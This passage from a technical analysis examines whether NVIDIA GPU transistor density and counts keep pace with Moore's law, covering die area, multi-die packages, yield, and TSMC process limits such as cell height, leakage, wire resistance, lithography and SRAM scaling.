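To match a doubling of density every two years since GP100, a Rubin die with 168 billion transistors would have to measure only 209 mm², and a Blackwell die 259 mm². Dies at the reticle limit are three to four times larger, so no plausible correction to the die areas could bring either generation up to that rate.

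### How the endpoints change the answer

The choice of chips changes the doubling time so much that density can even appear to be growing faster than Moore's law.

| From | To | Years | Density grew | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM200 (2015) | GH100 (2022) | 7 | 7.4× | 2.4 years |
| GM200 (2015) | Rubin (2026) | 11 | 14.7–15.8× | 2.8 years |
| GP100 (2016) | GH100 (2022) | 6 | 3.9× | 3.0 years |
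| GP100 (2016) | Rubin (2026) | 10 | 7.8–8.4× | 3.3–3.4 years |
| GV100 (2017) | GH100 (2022) | 5 | 3.8× | 2.6 years |
| GH100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | 4 | 2.0–2.1× | 3.7–4.0 years |
| GP102 (2016) | AD102 (2022) | 6 | 5.0× | 2.6 years |
| GP102 (2016) | GB202 (2025) | 9 | 4.9× | 3.9 years |
| TU102 (2018) | AD102 (2022) | 4 | 5.1× | 1.7 years |

Starting one year earlier, with GM200, shortens the doubling time to GH100 from 3.0 to 2.4 years, because the period then includes the jump from 28 nm to 16 nm. But that period leaves out most of the stall before the jump. From GK110, the first large 28 nm chip of 2012, to Rubin, density doubled about every 3.5 years.

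The consumer line's doubling time depends even more on the end point. Up to 2022, density doubled every 2.6 years, faster than in the datacenter line. GB202 then extended the period by three years without increasing density, which raised the doubling time to 3.9 years. The fastest rate in the table, 1.7 years, comes from starting at the end of a flat stretch (TU102) and finishing right after two jumps (AD102). The same five chips can therefore be used to argue for or against Moore's law, by quoting either 1.7 or 3.9 years.

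Comparing only the first datacenter chip on each new process reduces this effect. Density's doubling time was 2.9 years from GP100 to GA100, 3.4 years from GA100 to GH100, and 3.7 to 4.0 years from GH100 to Rubin. Each figure comes from a single pair of chips, and GH100 was unusually sparse for its process, so these figures are weak evidence of a steady slowdown.

Dates add a smaller error because the calculations use whole calendar years and NVIDIA often announces a chip months before it ships. Blackwell, for example, was announced in March 2024 but was due to ship later that year. If the six-year span from GP100 to GH100 were six months shorter or longer, the doubling time would be 2.8 or 3.3 years, respectively.

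### Jumps and flat stretches

The uneven rates make more sense when each step stands next to the process change behind it.

| Step | Change of process | Density multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| GM200 to GP100 | 28 nm to 16 nm | 1.9 |
| GP100 to GV100 | 16 nm to 12 nm | 1.03 |
| GV100 to GA100 | 12 nm to N7 | 2.5 |
| GA100 to GH100 | N7 to 4N | 1.5 |
| GH100 to Blackwell | 4N to 4NP | 1.2–1.3 |
| Blackwell to Rubin | 4NP to N3P | 1.5–1.7 |
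| GP102 to TU102 | 16 nm to 12 nm | 0.98 |
| TU102 to GA102 | TSMC 12 nm to Samsung 8 nm | 1.8 |
| GA102 to AD102 | Samsung 8 nm to TSMC 4N | 2.8 |
| AD102 to GB202 | None | 0.98 |

The step from 16 nm to 12 nm also changed the node name without much change in density. AnandTech describes NVIDIA's 12 nm process as a customised version with higher performance. GV100 had 38% more transistors than GP100, but almost all of the increase came from its 34% larger die.

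Density rose 2.8-fold from GA102 to AD102, the largest jump in the table, partly because GA102 was made on Samsung's less dense 8 nm process. When NVIDIA moved its gaming chips back to TSMC in 2022, they made up that lag and advanced a process generation at the same time. The increase is therefore a poor measure of how fast manufacturing was improving.

Blackwell is the exception to the pattern. Its 4NP process is a higher-performing version of 4N, and Smith notes that NVIDIA for once did not get the density gain of a major new node. But each die has 30% more transistors than GH100 and can be at most 5% larger, so density must have risen by at least 23%. Design is a likely explanation, since AD102, a large die made on 4N, had already reached 125 MTr/mm² in 2022, 27% more than GH100. Blackwell seems to have brought NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs up to a density that its gaming GPUs already had.

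Density roughly doubled between 2022 and 2026 if measured from GH100, but grew only about 1.6-fold if measured from AD102, NVIDIA's densest large chip in 2022. The smaller increase implies a doubling time of 5.4 to 6.2 years. AD102 is the better indication of the density 4N allowed, so density gains from manufacturing may have slowed more than the datacenter chips suggest. But Rubin may not reach the maximum density N3P allows either, so a large gaming die on N3P would make a fairer comparison.

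The measured doubling time also depends on when NVIDIA adopts a new process. AMD launched a GPU on TSMC's 7 nm process in 2018, with about 40 MTr/mm², while NVIDIA's new gaming chips that year were still on 12 nm. Smith found it curious that NVIDIA did not use a 3 nm process for Blackwell in 2024. Had NVIDIA achieved Rubin's density then, the doubling time from GP100 would have been about 2.7 years. It is unclear whether this was feasible for dies of that size, or at what cost, but a product decision like this can shift the doubling time by more than half a year.

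### What a dozen chips can establish

A trend line uses all the chips in a series, so it depends less on the first and last chips than a growth rate calculated from those two alone. If density grows at a constant rate, its logarithm plotted against time forms a straight line. Least squares, the standard method for fitting that line, minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points.

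For the six datacenter chips, assuming 830 mm² for each Blackwell and Rubin computing die, the line rises by 0.31 doublings a year:

1 / 0.31 = 3.2 years per doubling

Using 800 or 858 mm² instead changes this by less than 0.1 years. Every chip is within about 14% of the line. GV100 is the furthest below it, at the end of a flat stretch, and GA100 is the furthest above it, just after a jump.

The five consumer chips also give 3.2 years, which looks like strong confirmation but is partly luck. They fit their line much less well, with AD102 60% above it. The scatter around each line gives a rough margin of error:

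| Chips used | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Six datacenter chips | 3.2 years | 2.7–3.9 years |
| Four datacenter chips with published areas | 2.8 years | 2.0–5.0 years |
| Five consumer chips | 3.2 years | 1.8–13.5 years |

The consumer chips alone are consistent with density doubling every two years, but also with growth so slow that it would barely double in a decade. The four older datacenter chips alone are only just consistent with a two-year doubling time, and adding Blackwell and Rubin rules it out. The densities of those two are estimates, but their dies would have to be far smaller than NVIDIA describes to fit the two-year rate.

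These ranges wrongly assume that chips deviate from the trend independently and at random. The deviations come from the timing of process changes, and neighbouring chips often share a process. The ranges are therefore most useful as a sign that the data don't support a precise doubling time. Roughly three to three and a half years describes the datacenter line well, and any more exact figure depends on which chips are included.

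The data also favour exponential growth over growth by a constant amount each year, though less firmly. A straight line fitted to the densities by least squares rises by about 17 MTr/mm² a year. It gives GP100 a density of about 10 MTr/mm², when the actual figure is 25, and underestimates Rubin's by 13%. The exponential curve is closer to GP100's density and within 4% of Rubin's.

It is harder to tell whether the exponential growth itself is slowing. The doubling time was 2.8 years across the four chips up to 2022 and nearly four years from GH100 to Rubin, but the later rate is well within the margin of error of the earlier one. One more process generation arriving a year early or late could erase or double the difference.

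## Why do transistor counts per GPU still grow almost as fast as before?

NVIDIA's largest datacenter GPU had 15.3 billion transistors in 2016 (GP100) and has 336 billion in 2026 (Rubin). This 22-fold increase means the count doubled every 2.2 years, close to Moore's two years, even though density took about 3.3 years to double. The difference comes from using more silicon. GP100 was a single die of 610 mm², while Rubin has two computing dies of roughly 830 mm² each. Silicon area therefore grew about 2.7-fold and density about 8-fold.

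These factors multiply, so it is easier to compare them as doublings, which add up:

log₂(22) = log₂(8.1) + log₂(2.7), or about 4.46 = 3.01 + 1.44

Density supplied about two thirds of the growth and area one third. The same calculation for each generation, again assuming 830 mm² for each Blackwell and Rubin die, gives:

| Step | Doublings of transistor count | From density | From silicon area |
|---|---|---|---|
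| GP100 (2016) to GV100 (2017) | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| GV100 to GA100 (2020) | 1.36 | 1.34 | 0.02 |
| GA100 to GH100 (2022) | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| GH100 to Blackwell (2024) | 1.38 | 0.35 | 1.03 |
| Blackwell to Rubin (2026) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Whole period | 4.46 | 3.01 | 1.44 |

Some rows differ from their sums by 0.01 because of rounding. If Rubin's count includes its input/output dies, area contributed slightly more than the table shows.

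Nearly all the growth in area since 2016 came from a larger die in 2017 and a second die in 2024. The silicon area of each GPU has doubled about every seven years, the same rate as between 1999 and 2016, when NVIDIA's dies grew 5.5-fold. The match is partly luck, since it depends on the end points. But because area grew at the same rate in both periods, slower density growth explains essentially all of the slowdown in transistor count, which doubled every 1.7 years before 2016 and every 2.2 years after.

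### The reticle limit

The reticle is a plate that carries an enlarged pattern for one layer of the chip. A lithography machine shrinks the image fourfold, projects it onto the wafer, then moves the wafer and repeats the exposure. Each exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, which gives the limit of 858 mm². A die normally has to fit inside that rectangle, because otherwise its wires would need to line up across the border between two exposures.

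NVIDIA nearly reached the size limit in 2017 with GV100, which at 815 mm² filled 95% of the maximum die area. Later dies could be at most 5% larger, so transistor count could grow only about as fast as density. From GV100 in 2017 to GH100 in 2022, both doubled every 2.6 years.

### Two dies that work as one GPU

NVIDIA needed either a denser process or more than one die to increase transistor counts faster in 2024. Blackwell stayed on a 4 nm-class process and used two dies. The Next Platform (2024), a trade publication, suspected that TSMC's 3 nm process still had problems. The second die provided one of Blackwell's 1.38 doublings in transistor count, almost three quarters of the gain.

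Earlier designs also put two GPUs side by side, but software treated them as separate processors, and programmers had to divide the work between them. Ian Buck, an NVIDIA vice president, told The Next Platform that software treats Blackwell's two dies as a single GPU. This requires a very fast connection between the dies, because each is attached to only four of the package's eight memory stacks and has to fetch data in the other four through the other die.

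The connection, which NVIDIA calls NV-HBI, runs along the edge where the dies meet and carries 10 terabytes per second (TB/s). Smith presumes this means 5 TB/s in each direction. Blackwell's memory delivers 8 TB/s in total. If each die read half its data from the other's memory, about 2 TB/s would cross in each direction, well within the link's capacity. The rest is available for other traffic, such as data that one die needs from the other's cache. By comparison, the links from one Blackwell package to other GPUs carry 1.8 TB/s.

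### Yield and spare units

Splitting a large GPU into several dies also wastes less silicon. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of dies without any is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of zero events when the average number is D × A. Suppose D is 0.1:

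One die of 1,660 mm², if a machine could print it: e^(−1.66) = 19%

One die of 830 mm²: e^(−0.83) = 44%

One die of 415 mm²: e^(−0.415) = 66%

Two dies picked at random would both work only 19% of the time, no better than the single huge die. The gain comes from testing dies before assembly and combining only the good ones. Enough silicon for 100 GPUs would then produce 44 working GPUs if each used two dies, or 66 if each used four smaller dies, assuming nothing went wrong in assembly.

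It is unclear why NVIDIA didn't use four smaller dies. xpu.pub's *Nvidia Blackwell GPU Promises 30× Speedup, but Expect 3×* estimates that if 45% of Blackwell's dies worked, 64% of dies half that size would. Smaller dies would probably have been cheaper overall, and the article gives this as a reason to doubt NVIDIA's claim that dividing a GPU doesn't reduce performance. The suspicion is reasonable but not proof, because four dies need more connections, which take up area and power even when they don't slow the GPU down.

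The 45% was also hypothetical. Joseph Byrne, who wrote the article, later commented that the true yield might well be higher, because chips like Blackwell are well suited to redundancy. A GPU consists largely of identical computing units, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. GH100, for example, has 144 such units, but the main H100 product uses only 132.

Spare units make a large difference. Suppose the repeated units cover 60% of an 830 mm² die and there are enough spares for any defects that land on them. Only defects on the other 40% then ruin the die:

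e^(−0.4 × 0.83) = 72%

The yield rises from 44% to 72% without any improvement in the factory. As a side effect, the published count of 80 billion transistors for GH100 includes those in units that are switched off in the H100.

### A chip the size of a wafer

The American company Cerebras has taken both area and redundancy about as far as they can go. Its WSE-3 processor of 2024 has 4 trillion transistors on a single 46,225 mm² piece of silicon, roughly the largest square that fits on a standard wafer. The lithography machine still exposes one rectangle at a time, but Cerebras runs wires across the gaps between rectangles, where a manufacturer would normally cut the wafer into separate chips.

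With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip of this size would have about 46 defects, and almost no chips would be flawless. Cerebras therefore builds the chip from hundreds of thousands of small cores and routes connections around the faulty ones.

WSE-3, made on an older 5 nm process, has 12 times as many transistors as Rubin but less than half the density, at 87 million per square millimetre. Cerebras's first wafer-sized chip, in 2019, already had the same area, so later versions could gain transistors only through density. The count rose from 1.2 trillion to 4 trillion in five years, doubling every 2.9 years. NVIDIA's density grew at close to that pace from 2016 to 2022, so the Cerebras figure is a rough indication of how fast transistor counts grow when chip area is fixed.

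GPUs are still far smaller than a wafer. If density keeps doubling every 3.3 years, silicon area would have to double about every five years for transistor counts to double every two. At that rate, GPUs would grow from Rubin's size to a full wafer in about 24 years. Packaging, cost and power are likely to limit their area long before then.

### Rubin Ultra and Feynman

NVIDIA can evidently make packages with two reticle-sized dies in large numbers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the Vera Rubin platform, which combines Rubin GPUs with NVIDIA's Vera processor, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. Packages with four dies are harder to make. NVIDIA had planned to put four computing dies and 16 memory stacks in one package for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027.

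TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, places dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wires than a circuit board. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026), which cites Taiwan's Commercial Times, puts the four-die version at roughly 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit. That is 6,400 to 6,900 mm², or a square more than 80 mm on each side. The computing dies would cover about half of that area, and memory would take up most of the rest.

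Each part added to a package raises the chance of a failure, and a late failure wastes the good parts already in place. If each placement succeeded 99% of the time, 90% of packages with two dies and eight memory stacks would work, compared with 82% of those with four dies and 16 stacks. Large packages can also warp, because their materials expand by different amounts when heated. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* mentions warping and heat as reasons for a change of plan.

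By June 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis was reporting that NVIDIA had dropped the four-die version of Rubin Ultra for one with two dies (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, 2026). TrendForce had reported in April that production planning was still based on two dies. TweakTown describes a possible compromise in which two packages of two dies each would share a board. All these reports are unofficial. In July NVIDIA said "our roadmap is intact", but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that the company did not address a rumoured delay to the large server rack meant for Rubin Ultra.

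NVIDIA plans to stack dies on top of each other in Feynman, the generation due in 2028. Its March 2026 roadmap lists die stacking and custom memory (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU*). The manufacturing process is slightly less certain. Jon Peddie Research reports that Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, confirmed TSMC's A16, but a Chinese report from August still attributes that choice to industry sources (凤凰网, 2026, *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程*).

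Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, expect Feynman to use hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two dies directly, without solder, so the contacts can be much smaller and closer together. Stacking dies shortens the path between circuits, which saves time and power, but heat from one die may have to escape through another.

Stacking dies would also make density easier to misstate. If two identical dies are stacked, dividing their total transistor count by their combined area gives the same density as a single die. Dividing by the area they cover on the package doubles the figure, although no transistor has shrunk.

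Packages may also grow in area. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects TSMC to begin volume production on rectangular panels in the second half of 2028, according to TechNews' *輝達 Feynman 晶片有望搶頭香* (2026). Panels are meant to make packages above 9.5 reticles economical, because large packages waste less of a panel than of a round wafer. Market rumours link Feynman to this method. The four-die Rubin Ultra would have been smaller than 9.5 reticles, which suggests that the obstacle was yield and cost rather than an absolute limit on size.

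### Transistors per package as a measure

One reason to count transistors per package is that customers cannot buy half a Blackwell GPU, and their software treats it as one GPU. Another is that Moore never restricted the count to gains from shrinking transistors. In his 1975 accounting, larger dies supplied a factor of 20 in the 65,000-fold increase, or about 27% of the doublings. For NVIDIA since 2016, extra silicon has supplied 32% of the doublings. If we count this way, Moore's law still holds but slightly behind schedule, with a doubling every 2.2 years.

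But Moore was counting components on a single die. By that measure, NVIDIA went from 15.3 billion transistors to about 168 billion, doubling every 2.9 years. Factories had to reduce defects to make larger dies affordable, whereas adding a second die requires better packaging but no improvement in how the wafer is made. It also uses twice as much silicon. TrendForce expects AI chips to take 36% of the industry's 3 nm capacity in 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. Power rises too, from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,000 for the B200.

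Counting transistors by package is also awkward, because NVIDIA's figure of 336 billion for Rubin leaves out the memory in the same package. At one transistor per bit, the 288 gigabytes of memory adds about 2.3 trillion transistors, nearly seven times as many as the processor dies contain.

Most of the six trillion transistors that NVIDIA has claimed for a Vera Rubin board are probably in its memory. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new six-trillion transistor Vera Rubin 'superchip' for AI* points out that this "superchip" consists of three main packages, two of them GPUs, and assumes that the total includes memory. The GPUs' memory and processor dies alone would have about 5.3 trillion transistors. An even larger system can be counted as one GPU, since NVIDIA describes a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs as acting like "a single massive GPU", which would have 15 trillion transistors even without memory.

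Transistors per package is a fair measure of how much circuitry one GPU offers, but a poor measure of progress in shrinking transistors. For example, with four dies like Rubin's, Rubin Ultra would have had 672 billion transistors in 2027, and transistor counts in the datacenter line would have doubled every 2.0 years since 2016, matching Moore's schedule. With two dies, the doubling time would be 2.5 years, even though the transistors would be the same size.

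## Why does each new manufacturing process add less density?

NVIDIA has had to use more silicon because new manufacturing processes add much less density than they once did. TSMC's densest logic became about three times as dense between its 16 nm process (N16) and N7, but only about 1.7 times as dense between N5 and N2, its newest process in volume production. Transistors and wires are now so close together that leakage, electrical resistance and the difficulty of printing them make closer spacing hard to achieve. Engineers have partly compensated by simplifying logic cells, but there is little left to remove. SRAM, the fast memory on the same die, hardly shrank at all between 2020 and 2025.

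### TSMC's steps from N16 to N2

| Process | Volume production | TSMC's stated logic gain | TSMC's stated chip gain | Peak logic density, estimate (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 | 2014 | – | – | 29 |
| N7 | 2018 | more than 3× N16 | – | 91 |
| N5 | 2020 | 1.7–1.84× N7 | – | 138 |
| N3 | late 2022 | about 1.7× N5 | – | 229 |
| N3E | late 2023 | about 1.6× N5 | about 1.3× N5 | 216 |
| N2 | late 2025 | – | more than 1.15× N3E | 236 |

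The estimates in the last column use Bohr's formula. Those for N16, N7 and N5 are calculated from the cell dimensions. The N2 estimate is less certain. Design & Reuse's *Rapidus 2HP 2 nm Node to Match TSMC N2 on Logic Density* (2025) attributes it to the analyst Kurnal.

In a reply to Nenni's forum post *2nm Leaked Logic Density Comparison from X (Rapidus TSMC, Intel Samsung)*, one commenter called Kurnal's TSMC figures suspicious because they make N2 only 1.03 times as dense as N3, when TSMC had promised more than 1.1. But the promise seems to refer to N3E, as Jones (2025) notes in *IEDM 2025*, and N3E is less dense than the original N3. If N3E is less dense than N3 by the amount TSMC's stated logic gains imply, it has about 216 million transistors per square millimetre, and N2 is 1.09 times as dense. That is still below TSMC's figure of 1.15, but TSMC's figure describes a mixed chip and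 so includes improvements in memory.

With these estimates, the doubling times are:

N16 to N7: 4 × 0.693 / ln(3.16) = 2.4 years

N5 to N2: 5.5 × 0.693 / ln(1.72) = 7.0 years

N16 to N2: 11 × 0.693 / ln(8.2) = 3.6 years

TSMC's own chip figures suggest that density has grown even more slowly since N5. It increased by a factor of 1.3 and then 1.15, or about 1.5 in total over five and a half years. At that rate, density doubles every nine to ten years.

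Over the whole series, the doubling time is close to the 3.3 years for NVIDIA's datacenter line. Logic density increased about eightfold between N16 and N3, as did the density of NVIDIA's GPUs between GP100 and Rubin. The match is partly coincidence, since GPUs also contain memory and interface circuits, which shrank less. Rubin is made on a version of N3, so it already includes the last large density increase in the table.

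Longer intervals between processes add to the slowdown. Chip makers once developed a new process every 18 to 24 months and now take 24 to 36, according to *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025). If each process adds 15% to density, density doubles in about ten years when processes arrive every two years, and in almost fifteen when they arrive every three.

### Intel 18A and Samsung's 2 nm process

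TSMC's rivals have not avoided the slowdown. TechInsights estimates peak logic density at 313 MTr/mm² for TSMC's N2, 238 for Intel's 18A and 231 for Samsung's 2 nm process, SF2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. Kurnal estimates 236 for N2 and 184 for 18A. TechInsights' figures are about 30% higher than Kurnal's, but both sets make N2 roughly 1.3 times as dense as 18A.

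All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* warns that such figures depend strongly on the assumed mix of cells, so TechInsights' 313 for N2 can't simply replace the 236 in the table. Dividing 313 by 1.15 gives 272 for N3E, where the table has 216, so most of the disagreement comes from the counting method and existed before N2. Jones explains that TechInsights measured N3E for this estimate, not N2, and relied on the improvement TSMC had announced.

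All three companies started 2 nm-class production within about half a year of each other. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* dates Samsung's start to around mid-2025, Intel's to November and TSMC's to December. Jones expects Intel's 18A to be the fastest of the three processes, but TSMC falling behind doesn't explain N2's small density gain.

### Height, width and fins

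A logic cell's height is its number of tracks (parallel lanes for wires) times the distance from one wire to the next, and its width is a multiple of the distance from one gate to the next. Manufacturers can shrink a cell by moving wires or gates closer together, using fewer tracks, or leaving fewer inactive gates between neighbouring cells.

| | N16 | N7 | N5 | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate spacing (nm) | 90 | 57 | 51 | 45 |
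| Finest wire spacing (nm) | 64 | 40 | 28 | 23 |
| Cell height (nm) | 480 | 240 | 210 | about 143 |
| Height in tracks | 7.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Inactive gates between cells | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The wire spacings from N7 onwards appear in the forum thread that Chen started, *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes*. The last spacing is for N3E, and the table assumes that N3 has the same one. James reports that N3's gates are 6 nm closer together than N5's. The height for N3 is calculated from the density estimate of 229, so it is only as accurate as that estimate.

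Dividing each dimension by its successor shows how much each change contributed:

| Density multiplied by | N16 to N7 | N7 to N5 | N5 to N3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer gates | 1.58 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Closer wires | 1.60 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| Number of tracks | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Less space between cells | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| All changes | 3.16 | 1.52 | 1.66 |

Closer spacing alone raised density 2.5-fold between N16 and N7. Between N5 and N3 it supplied a factor of only 1.38.

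From N7 to N5, wires moved 30% closer together, but cells became only 12.5% shorter because the wires no longer determined cell height. Each cell needs two kinds of transistor, placed one above the other when the chip is viewed from above, with a gap between them. N5's dense cells kept two fins (upright channels) for each kind, and finer wires couldn't reduce the space taken up by the fins and the gap.

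Removing fins makes cells shorter. N5's two-fin cells are 70 nm shorter than its three-fin cells, so a cell with one fin for each kind of transistor would be about 140 nm high. N3 lets designers alternate rows of two-fin and one-fin cells, a technique TSMC calls FinFlex. On N5 such rows would average 175 nm. Shrinking that in proportion to the wires gives:

175 × 23 / 28 = 144 nm

This is almost exactly the height implied by the density estimate. It suggests that removing fins and narrowing the spacing contributed about equally to N3's shorter cells.

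Engineers in Chen's thread disagreed about the source of N3's gains. A chip designer who had laid out circuits on both processes credited FinFlex with much of the density gain and nearly all of the power saving. Another participant objected that N3 had needed large process changes, including closer wires and less distance between transistors. Both are partly right about density, since closer gates and wires account for a factor of 1.38 and fewer tracks for 1.21, but the short cells also required the process changes.

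A transistor needs at least one fin, so designers can't keep shrinking cells by removing fins. If every row on N3 had one-fin cells, the average height would fall from about 144 to 115 nm, a one-time density gain of 1.25 times. Some of the saved area would be lost again, because one fin carries about half the current of two, and designers would have to put more gates side by side wherever a cell must drive a long wire. The space between cells has a similar limit, and TSMC has already cut it from two inactive gates to one.

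N2 changed cell height and gate spacing very little. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) gives leaked values of 138 for N2's cell height and 45 for its gate spacing. If these are right, cells are about 3% shorter than on N3 and the gates are no closer together. Even the experimental stacked transistors that Samsung presented in 2026 have a gate spacing of 42 nm, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026).

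### Leakage and gate-all-around transistors

A transistor switches off when the voltage on its gate stops current from flowing through the channel beneath it. As the gate gets shorter, the two ends of the channel get closer together, and the voltage at one end can pull current through even when the gate is off. At very short distances, electrons can also tunnel through barriers that should stop them. *Is Moore's law dead?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, lists this tunneling as one of the limits. Even a small leak in each transistor wastes a lot of power when there are billions of them, so designers can't shorten the gate freely.

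This limits density because the gate spacing has to fit the gate, an insulating layer on each side, and a metal contact that brings current to the transistor. Suppose the gate takes 16 nm and the two insulating layers take 6 nm each. A spacing of 48 nm leaves 20 nm for the contact, and a spacing of 42 nm leaves 14 nm. Moving the gates 12.5% closer would make the contact 30% narrower, unless engineers could also shorten the gate or thin the insulation.

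Wrapping the gate around more of the channel gives it better control, which allows a shorter gate for the same leakage. TSMC used flat transistors, with the gate on one side of the channel, until 2014. TSMC's *Transistor Structure* explains that finFETs, introduced at 16 nm, overcame the poor control that had limited flat transistors. In a finFET, the gate covers three sides of each fin. Fins also carry current along their height, so a taller fin can deliver more current without taking up more of the surface, which helped designers use fewer fins.

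N2 uses gate-all-around transistors, which replace fins with stacked nanosheets, thin horizontal layers of silicon. The gate surrounds each nanosheet on all four sides. Besides better control, this design offers high current and adjustable width, as LaPedus notes in *Intel, TSMC To Describe Next-Gen Transistors at IEDM*. A finFET has one fin or two, but a designer can make a nanosheet slightly wider or narrower to suit the circuit.

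So far, nanosheets have mainly improved power and speed. TSMC's *Logic* lists a 15% gain in speed or a 30% cut in power for N2, alongside the 1.15-fold gain in density. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) credits nearly all of these advantages to nanosheets and to NanoFlex, FinFlex's successor for mixing different cells. This is consistent with the small change in dimensions, since nanosheets removed an obstacle to further shrinking but don't by themselves bring gates or wires closer together.

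### Resistance in contacts and wires

Thinner wires resist current more. A wire's resistance is its resistivity times its length, divided by its cross-section. If all its dimensions shrink to 0.7 of their previous value, then:

resistance = 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7) = 1.43 times the old value

The real increase is larger. Copper wires need a lining that keeps the metal from spreading into the surrounding material, and this lining takes up a larger share of the wire as the wire gets thinner. Electrons also collide more often with the sides of a very narrow wire, which raises the copper's resistivity. The same problem affects the contacts to each transistor and the vias, the vertical connections between layers of wiring.

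Higher resistance slows signals and wastes power, so making a chip denser can also make it slower. Wires that run closer together also have more capacitance. The chip designer in Chen's thread found that on N3 this extra capacitance roughly cancelled the saving from shorter wires. Designers therefore don't always use the closest spacing a process allows.

New metals can help. Jones expects manufacturers to introduce molybdenum in vias for the fastest chips, and later in the most critical wires. But new metals mostly recover performance lost to shrinking.

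### Lithography and extreme ultraviolet light

A lithography machine can't print lines at any spacing in a single exposure. The theoretical minimum is:

smallest spacing = wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can collect. The older machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and have a numerical aperture of up to 1.35, so their minimum pitch, the distance between the centers of adjacent lines, is about 71 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. At their standard numerical aperture of 0.33, the minimum pitch is about 20 nm, though random variations in the exposure make the practical minimum larger.

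TSMC first made N7 with the older machines, so it had to split patterns such as the 40 nm wires among several steps. Each additional step costs money and can introduce misalignment. EUV increased density mainly by making N5's 28 nm wires practical without further splitting, but it did not reduce leakage or resistance.

That relief lasted about one generation. N3's 23 nm spacing is so close to the theoretical limit that TSMC again needed more than one exposure for some layers, this time on much more expensive EUV machines. According to James, TSMC cut costs in N3E by returning to single exposures on some of those layers, which gave up some of N3's density. The denser process worked, but TSMC judged that many customers would be better off with a cheaper one. The slowdown is therefore partly economic, because getting closer to the physical limits makes manufacturing more expensive.

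### Why SRAM stopped shrinking

The standard measure for SRAM is the area of its bit cell, the six transistors that store one bit.

| Process | Production | Bit cell (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | 0.0270 |
| N5 | 2020 | 0.021 |
| N3 | late 2022 | 0.0199 |
| N3E | late 2023 | 0.021 |
| N2 | late 2025 | 0.021 |

The SRAM cell shrank by 22% over the seven years from N7 to N2, while peak logic density rose about 2.6-fold. All of the cell's shrinkage came with N5. N3 made the cell about 5% smaller, but N3E returned it to its N5 size.

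Most of the changes that shrank logic could not shrink SRAM. Its densest cells already had only one fin per transistor, so there were none to remove. They also already sat side by side in a grid, without the inactive gates that separate logic cells. Placing gates closer together should still have shrunk SRAM, because a bit cell is two gate spacings long. N3's gates were 12% closer than N5's, but the cell became only 5% smaller, so it must have grown in the other direction.

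Reading and writing the cell also place conflicting demands on its transistors. Two of the six connect the cell to the outside, and the other four hold the stored value. Weak connecting transistors make reading safe but writing difficult, while strong ones make writing easy but can let a read flip the bit. When every transistor has one fin, designers can't adjust this balance by changing the number of fins. Very small transistors also vary more from one to the next, and a large cache needs a very low failure rate. The 128 MB cache on NVIDIA's GB202 has about a billion bits, so a fault in one cell per million would affect about a thousand cells.

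N2 raised the density of finished memory even though the cell stayed the same size. A block of SRAM also contains circuits that select cells, read them and write to them. On N7, Jones calculates, the cells covered only 67.5% of a block:

25.0 million bits per mm² × 0.0270 µm² = 0.675 mm²

For N2, LaPedus reports 38.1 million bits per square millimetre, 10% more than on the previous process. With a cell of 0.021 µm², the cells cover 80% of the block. Nanosheets made this density possible because they leak less. Cells in a column share a wire called a bitline, and leakage from the idle cells can mask the signal from the one being read. TSMC could connect at most 256 cells to a bitline with finFETs but 512 with nanosheets, so the block needs fewer surrounding circuits. Even if cells of this size covered the whole block, density would rise by only another 25%.

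Early reports gave a more optimistic figure. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* put N2's cell at 0.0175 µm² and attributed this to a TSMC conference paper. But Jones found no cell size in that paper, only the density of whole blocks, and TSMC's later paper gave 0.021 µm². Assuming that cells still covered about two thirds of the block gives the lower figure, so it was probably an inference.

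Intel's densest SRAM cell on 18A also measures 0.021 µm², which is 12% smaller than its finFET design but no smaller than the cell TSMC introduced in 2020. PhoneArena's *Intel and TSMC's latest advanced nodes compete* lists the same SRAM block density for 18A and N2, although N2's logic is much denser.

### A chip that is half SRAM

A die of 100 mm² with 50 mm² of logic and 50 mm² of SRAM shows how much this matters. Suppose each new process doubles logic density, as Moore's law would require, and leaves SRAM unchanged:

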